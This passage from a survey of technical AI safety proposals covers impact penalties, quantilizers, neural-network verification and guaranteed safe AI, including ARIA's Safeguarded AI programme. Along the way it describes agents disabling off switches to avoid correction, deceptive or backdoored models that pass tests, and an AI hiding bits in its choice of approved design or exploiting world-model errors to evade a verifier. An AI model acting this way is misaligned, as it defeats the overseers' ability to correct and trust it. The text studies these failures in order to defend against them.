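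Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves the agent able to collect 10 for one and 6 for the other. Smashing a machine changes these to 7 and 6, for a penalty of 3. Seizing control of a second machine changes them to 14 and 8, for a penalty of 6. With *λ* at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.13 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it applies to gaining power as well as losing it. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding correction, since doing so would let it keep more of its abilities.

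Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or by taking a route that avoided this. Each auxiliary goal assigned random numbers to the possible states of the grid and contained no information about what counted as a side effect. Five such goals were enough to make the agent avoid the damage, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is often tied to the ability to achieve others.

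The simplest version failed a test in which the agent would shut down unless it disabled an off switch within two steps. This version compares acting now with doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal. If that goal is to stay on, the agent would disable the switch a step later anyway, so disabling it now brings a penalty of only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with shutting down would have made the penalty 250 under the experiment's settings. Turner and colleagues propose comparing predicted results several steps ahead, but this requires a model that predicts them correctly.

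Larger problems remain outside grid worlds. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, even when it is dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway. The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities, so an action could hurt somebody without raising the penalty much. Useful work may also require large changes, and in these tests an agent with *λ* above 1 never finished a task by reaching its goal.

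The choice of *λ* therefore matters, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a way to adjust it during use. It replaces the *Q* values with arbitrary scoring functions and uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that correct a setting in response to observed errors. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of observations. The guarantee is useful when people can recognise each bad outcome and recover from it, but it offers little protection against a one-time disaster, because no later adjustment can repair the damage.

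### Sampling from ordinary actions

Limiting how hard an agent optimises can also reduce how much needs to be specified. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces this approach partly to work by Taylor in 2016. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some ordinary source, such as a human worker, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

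Selecting from the best fraction *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. Therefore, for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of ordinary actions

Suppose a worker is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which causes a catastrophe with a harm of 1. The ordinary expected harm is 0.0001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 plans. In the worst case, the catastrophic plan is among them, and the expected harm is 1/100, or 0.01. If the catastrophic plan ranked first, an agent that always took the top-ranked plan would cause the catastrophe every time. The limit holds without anyone specifying the harm, so it applies even to harms that the designers never considered.

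*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a similar benefit when some reported rewards are false. Suppose an agent chooses at random among 1,000 states with a reported reward of at least 0.9, but 10 of those reports are false and the true reward is zero. If the agent can stay in the state it chooses, its average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. An agent that maximised reported reward might settle in one of the 10 states with no true reward. The guarantee is much weaker when the agent cannot stay in high-reward states.

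A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If each choice carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, 100 independent choices carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The method cannot easily produce exceptional results either. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, *q* would have to be about 0.000001 for the quantilizer to be likely to choose it. With the ordinary cost used above, the limit on expected cost would then be 100, far more than the cost of the catastrophe.

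The method also assumes that ordinary human actions are safe when the AI takes them. Most people who ask strangers for money or passwords are refused, so their requests do little damage. A far more persuasive AI could make the same requests and succeed. The base distribution would have to reflect the harm the AI's actions would do, which nobody could learn just by watching people.

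## Proving properties of neural networks

A programmer who writes an absolute-value routine can explain why each branch is there, and the proof follows those reasons. A neural network is also a program, but it repeats the same few steps in every layer: it multiplies the layer's inputs by stored numbers called weights or parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's outputs score well on examples. No programmer chooses them, so nobody can explain what any one weight is for. A verifier therefore has no designer's reasoning to follow and must work out what the network can do from the arithmetic alone.

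As with ordinary code, the specification usually consists of a precondition and a postcondition.

### Following ranges through the layers

The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces each number with a range. Suppose *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, *y* lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a node computes *x* − *y*. The smallest possible result is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation for every node gives a range for the output. If that range lies inside the range the specification allows, the network has the property.

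The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two nodes both pass on *x*, and a later node subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method records only that each value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so it calculates a range from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This range is correct, since it contains 0, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.1. Later layers can multiply such errors until the final range is too wide to be useful.

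One remedy is to split the input range into pieces. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.6, the method limits *x* − *x* to between −0.1 and 0.1. Smaller pieces give tighter limits, but the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of inputs. Splitting five inputs into ten pieces each makes 100,000 combinations, and splitting the 3,072 colour values in a tiny photograph into two pieces each makes a 925-digit number of them. Better tools also carry formulas through the network instead of ranges alone, so that *x* − *x* cancels.

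### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The simple rule at each node is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Two such nodes can compute an absolute value, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). If *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation gives each node a range of 0 to 1 and the sum a range of 0 to 2. Treating negative and positive *x* separately leaves only linear arithmetic and gives the exact range, 0 to 1. But a network with *n* ReLU nodes may have 2ⁿ such cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

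*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that avoids most of these cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that would break the specification. The algorithm gives every node a trial value, temporarily lets some of these values violate the ReLU rule, and repairs them step by step. It splits a node into its two cases only when the repairs do not resolve the violation. The search ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

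Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, while earlier dedicated tools had managed perhaps 10 or 20 in a single hidden layer. The network takes measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, then advises a turn or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. They proved, for example, that it always reports this when the intruder is far enough away, and never when the intruder is close and on a collision course. These specifications are unusually meaningful because every input is a physical quantity, but they describe only the network's advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft fly.

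Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. The search is certain to end, which isn't true for some questions about programs in general. The result concerns the worst case, and tools have become much faster on the networks people actually train.

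### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools. Eight teams entered the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 186 problems about the aircraft networks originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

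The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. These totals do not show how often a tool would succeed on an arbitrary network, because the entrants voted on which sets of questions to include, and almost a third came from a single set about very small networks.

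The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this network, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. Frontier language models are far larger. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay discussed further below, refers to models with trillions of parameters, and one trillion is about 7,000 times 138 million. Language models are also transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic than plain ReLU networks. The competition's questions on image-classifying transformers use networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which the proposers shrank to make verification feasible.

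*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes as far as GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model still predicts the same next word fragment when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. The calculated limits are approximate, so the method widens them by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 let through some false certificates. A factor of 2 let through none in 450 test cases, but it cut the share of certified cases from 54 to 40 per cent at one size of change. Because the safety factor was chosen by testing, the certificates are useful evidence but not proof.

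Even the competition's proofs are less secure than the one for seL4. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, mainly because of a late bug, and the winner did so once. Organisers catch such errors when tools disagree or when they designed the problem to have a known answer. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to make every tool supply a proof when it claims that no counterexample exists. Until then, users must trust the whole verifier rather than a small proof checker. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

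Verification often shows that a network lacks the property. On 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no proofs. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network labelled 84 per cent of small test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the network would still label them correctly if each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. For a similar network and changes of up to 8, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

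### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks because it doesn't require analyzing the weights. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the input changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so an answer that had a clear majority remains the most common.

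Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the majority could change. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the leading answer has a probability of at least *p*, which must be more than one half, then the answer stays the same within a distance of

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1 and *R* is about 0.5. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values.

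The formula is exact, but the user has to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies and accept a small chance, perhaps one in 1,000, that the estimate is too high and the certificate false. The guarantee covers one input at a time and applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. It also covers only changes within that distance, so it may not hold if somebody rotates the picture or photographs the object from another side. Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes a line of negative results about the method.

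Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49 per cent of the test images, the smoothed classifier gave the right label and had a certificate for changes smaller than 0.5. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so such a change could alter one value by half its range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical input, it would alter each by about a third of one step out of 255, which is too small to see. No other method with a proof had worked on ImageNet at the time.

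### Stable is different from safe

A proof of stability shows that a network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, whether or not that answer is correct. A collision-avoidance network that always reported "clear of conflict" would be stable for every input, but aircraft relying on it would crash. Stability is valuable for a picture classifier because a person has already labelled the original picture, so if the network's answer matches the label, it is also correct for slightly altered versions. Nobody has such a label for a new business plan or piece of research, and it is unclear which other plans or research should count as close to it.

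In the competition's safeNLP problems, the proofs cover only the last part of a language system. The problems concern chatbots that should admit to being machines when asked, or that should handle medical questions safely. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a tiny network then classifies it. The researchers reworded each question in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. The specification requires the tiny network to give every point in the box the same correct classification. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

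Even the 418 proofs do not cover every rewording, because some may fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the numbers or what the chatbot says next.

A proof comes closer to establishing safety when it covers what happens after the network acts. Another set of questions combines each network with equations for the system it controls. The tools try to prove that the system never leaves a safe region, wherever in that region it starts. Three tools settled all 12 cases, six of them with proofs. Staying in the region is a real safety property, as long as the equations are accurate. But only two to six numbers described the state of each system, whereas a powerful AI would act on a world that nobody can describe so briefly.

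### Proofs that use an explanation

Ideally, a proof about a large network would cover everything the network is likely to do, but there are too many possible inputs to check one neighbourhood at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, and this knowledge could shorten a proof. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list.

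With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, one could prove the network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million lists, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the network works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and then copies it. A verifier program can check these two steps separately, with far fewer comparisons than there are possible lists. It takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, this minimum will be low but still correct, so users don't need to trust whoever supplied the explanation, as with proof-carrying code.

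Gross and colleagues found that better understanding gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave higher minimums. Their main obstacle was structureless error. A trained network contains many small irregularities that the explanation leaves out, and a proof must assume they all push in the worst direction. If 100 irregularities can each shift the output by 0.01 either way, the proof must allow for a shift of 1, although the typical total is only about 0.1 if they are unrelated. Interval propagation loosens bounds in the same way.

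The networks were also toy models that lacked several standard parts of a language model, and the proofs revealed nothing new about how the networks worked. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity. This use is worthwhile but much less ambitious than certifying an AI.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) work on heuristic arguments instead of proofs. These arguments estimate what a computation will do by assuming, for instance, that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. In the example of the 100 irregularities, a heuristic argument would predict a shift of about 0.1. That prediction could be wrong, and finding a connection would change it.

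ARC also wants to avoid relying on tests. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about one chance in a thousand of revealing it, and a deceptive model might behave well on every input that looked like a test. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's weights, even if nobody has seen an example, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

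Its clearest success came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple networks without running any inputs through them. Their method passes averages, correlations and finer statistics from layer to layer, whereas interval propagation passes ranges. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

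They also proved that one version of the method is about *n* times faster than sampling for networks with a fixed number of layers, each *n* nodes wide, when the user wants a sufficiently precise estimate. The theorem assumes that each node applies a smoother rule than ReLU, the rule used in the experiments. A more serious limitation is that the weights were random. Training gives a network its abilities, and any dangerous tendencies, by moving the weights away from randomness.

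Nobody yet knows how to find such learned structure in general and use it in the estimates. One of ARC's researchers writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If the same could happen to a network's weights, inspecting the finished network would not reveal this structure, so ARC plans to watch it form during training. Related work on detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold because nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture.

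*Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, which the director gives less than even odds. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the plan, gives an intuition in its favour. Training compresses facts such as "apples fall" and "pears fall" into a general rule, even though one might have doubted this was possible, so a similar search might find good explanations too.

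ARC's executive director gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Even if ARC succeeded, the problem of specification would remain, because a probability of catastrophe is meaningful only once somebody has defined catastrophe. ARC's researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

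## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, but it is sometimes possible to prove that a plan is safe without knowing anything about the network that produced it. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for using such proofs to get work out of a powerful AI that people don't understand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name and set out the structure that the proposals share.

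### The three parts

A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. Given the current situation and a proposed action, it gives the possible results. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable, or the highest acceptable probability of a bad result. The verifier uses the world model to check the action against the specification. It tries to produce a proof certificate that the action complies, or a proven limit on the probability of a breach.

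Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank that must stay below 50 degrees. According to the world model, the tank is between 20 and 22 degrees, and heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. If the AI proposes nine minutes of heating, the temperature cannot exceed 22 + 9 × 3 = 49 degrees, so the verifier approves the proposal. Ten minutes could bring the tank to 52 degrees, so the verifier rejects it, even though a typical result would be about 41. Without a world model, the specification could restrict only the AI's output, such as the number of minutes, and someone would have to work out beforehand which numbers were dangerous.

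The proof depends heavily on the world model, but not on how the AI arrived at nine minutes. By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. They also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. Once the tank is certain to stay below 50 degrees, the AI gains nothing by making it safer still, whereas an agent that maximises a utility function may always find a way to score slightly higher.

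The paper ranks the many ways to build each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. Each column in this table has its own scale, so level 3 in one column is not equivalent to level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
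| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | An automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
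| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas written by AI, with every part audited by people | An automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
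| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model would show only that the AI is safe inside a simulator that nobody understands. A system can mix levels, with an exact model of its own machinery and a looser one of the people around it. For specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues point to formal definitions of harm, such as the one by Beckers and colleagues.

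### The case against relying on tests

Developers mostly judge an AI's safety by testing it, but tests can miss faults. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver having to step in. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it then probably fails less than once per million miles, but this is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one failure per billion miles, testers would need about 3 billion miles without a failure. The result would also apply only while conditions stayed the same, and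 other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

Tests could miss deliberate sabotage as well as the deceptive models that worry ARC. Somebody might have trained the AI to misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, and cryptographic methods can make such a trigger extremely hard to find. A proof that covered every input would also cover the trigger.

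Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for modelling but a weaker one for proof, because structural engineers use their models to estimate loads and tolerances and do not prove that a bridge will stand. The paper recommends funding both cheap tests and ambitious proofs, since nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

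### Proofs for a superintelligence that nobody trusts

Two of the paper's co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, make a much stronger claim in an earlier proposal, *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI that is more intelligent than people. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

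They extend proof-carrying code, Necula's method for accepting programs from untrusted authors, to physical machines. Secure hardware would check that an action complies with a formal specification before carrying it out, and they call such an arrangement a provable contract. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. Provable contracts could stop this attack at several points:

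- The design software would refuse to produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans.
- The processors in data centres would refuse to run uncertified AI programs.
- The DNA synthesiser and the drones would refuse to operate without safety proofs of their own.

The machine would comply because it would be unable to do otherwise. It would not need to fear a court, and nobody would have to detect and punish breaches, as they must to enforce norms.

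Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful systems in use would be ordinary code with a proof attached, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would help produce this code from what the networks have learned. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success. An automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact specification, but networks are most useful for tasks that lack one, such as recognising a face. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

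Tegmark and Omohundro are right that intelligence does not help anyone prove a falsehood to a sound checker. Their claim about impossible actions is less certain, because the proof covers only a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

A more distant worry is that physicists may revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof based on current physics might then become irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's best theories appear completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This works only if the AI cannot find effects that physicists have missed. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepts a similar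 limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She intends the method for AI that is too dangerous for people to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She therefore does not claim that it would constrain a superintelligence of unlimited ability.

Provable contracts also need large-scale human cooperation. Tegmark and Omohundro want every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to follow a global standard. If one manufacturer sold powerful processors without the checks, an AI running on them would be free of the restrictions. The hardware would make forbidden actions technically impossible, so people would not have to rely on norms between themselves and the AI, but they would still need laws and norms among themselves to get the hardware built and used.

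### A million actions and one world model

A simple calculation shows how much a guarantee depends on its world model. Suppose a verifier proves that each action an AI takes has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, and the AI takes a million actions. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the events are connected:

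1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

This assumes that the world model is right. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong, and anything might happen in that case, the limit becomes:

1 per cent + 0.1 per cent = 1.1 per cent

Better proofs would hardly improve this figure. Cutting the proved limit for each action by a factor of a thousand would reduce the total only to 1.0001 per cent, while halving the chance of a wrong model would reduce it to 0.6 per cent.

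It also matters whether the 1 per cent covers the whole period or each step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps. An AI proved safe relative to this model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a million steps and an error rate of one in a million, this lower bound is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

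A proof establishes the one-in-a-billion limit, but people have to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. For the chemical tank, engineers could base that judgement on long experience with similar tanks. An AI that runs a company or does original research will meet situations with no such record, and its own actions will help create them.

An AI that wants to do something the specification forbids may also look for an action that the model wrongly classes as safe. A model that is wrong about one ordinary action in a million could be wrong about most of the actions such an AI proposes, so its error rate in normal use would be a poor measure of the danger.

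To reduce the risk from a wrong model, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two diverge. People could also approve the AI for a short period at a time. In the tank example, the range of possible temperatures widens with every minute, so proofs about short periods are easier. Short approvals give people regular chances to correct the model, but they do not by themselves reduce the total risk over a year, because the risks of the separate periods add up. Neither measure helps if the first sign of an error is an irreversible disaster.

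Commenting on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The guarantee that proponents describe depends on the world model, so monitoring doesn't contradict that guarantee. But the remark is fair to the extent that the word "guaranteed" leads people to expect something unconditional.

### Cells, people and the physical world

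Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk in one analysis he cites. On that estimate, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

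Dickson also points out that safety proofs for physical machines would be extremely valuable even without any threat from AI, so he thinks we could easily name several examples if they were practical. Yet no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, despite heavy investment and the obvious danger to life.

Dickson describes the proponents as seeking failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, in a reply to his post, objects that a specification can allow some probability of harm. The objection is right about the 2024 framework, which explicitly includes probabilistic limits. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about things an AI provably cannot do.

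Biology is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a conservative limit. Dickson replies that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. By 2024, scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of storage. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

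Ammann answers that a useful model needs to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, even if it leaves a great deal open. The model of the tank is sound if heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute, even though it doesn't describe individual molecules. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting point, because a range is enough.

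She applies this to viruses. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by modelling each pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells, and finding that no pair could let the virus into a cell. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

This is a far smaller task than simulating a body, so Dickson asks for more than a safety proof needs. It would still be very hard, and Ammann says it is beyond current capabilities. Somebody would have to prove that the calculations never miss a dangerous pair. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. And it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson notes that somebody might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proofs of DNA safety would require something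 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier task, which is to build a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That would be worthwhile, but it would not stop an AI that designed a new pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. This is reasonable for a warehouse robot, which can slow down whenever a person might step in front of it. For an AI that gives advice, the range would have to include people using accurate information to cause harm, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. Ammann accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots, but thinks it suits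 areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic effects do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks this looks like a retreat. He complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method can work, but about an urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of useful work, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do. These benefits are real, but they don't include control over a general-purpose AI that somebody runs without a verifier.

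Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that the world is not too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if the world is predictable enough for that, an accurate enough world model must be possible. But the AI's own model might be buried in its weights, where no verifier could use it. A safety proof must also cover every plan that the verifier might approve, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds responds that this only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time examining particular threats directly.

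Even a correct proof that an AI's answer meets the specification might not rule out harm. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, the AI can send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing among them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one solution exists. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. Most engineering problems have many good solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

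Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and a customer who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect it. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, but she agrees that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

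### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and aims to turn these ideas into working tools. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan had three technical areas. The first was building languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, the second was training AI systems to use them, and the third was applying the results to real problems. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

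ARIA announced a change of direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills that the machine-learning area was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications for the area's main phase closed, he told colleagues that he would probably not select any team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop, and they did. The £18 million set aside for that area went to the tools.

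This partly weakens another of Dickson's arguments, that AI would not greatly help with formal verification until it was too late. He had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help build world models and gather the data for them, and ARIA's decision is not evidence about that.

According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. The earlier aim was to demonstrate a way of offering AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

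Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a related reason in the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a significant change for anyone who hoped to control a powerful AI with a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper restrains an AI only if the people running that AI choose to use one, whereas verified software protects its owners against AI that other people run.

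By mid-2026 the programme had produced groundwork but no full demonstration. Its web page describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains that had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun work with industrial partners. The page describes no advanced AI operating under a guarantee that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. Under the new thesis, such demonstrations are still to be done before the programme ends in late 2027. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

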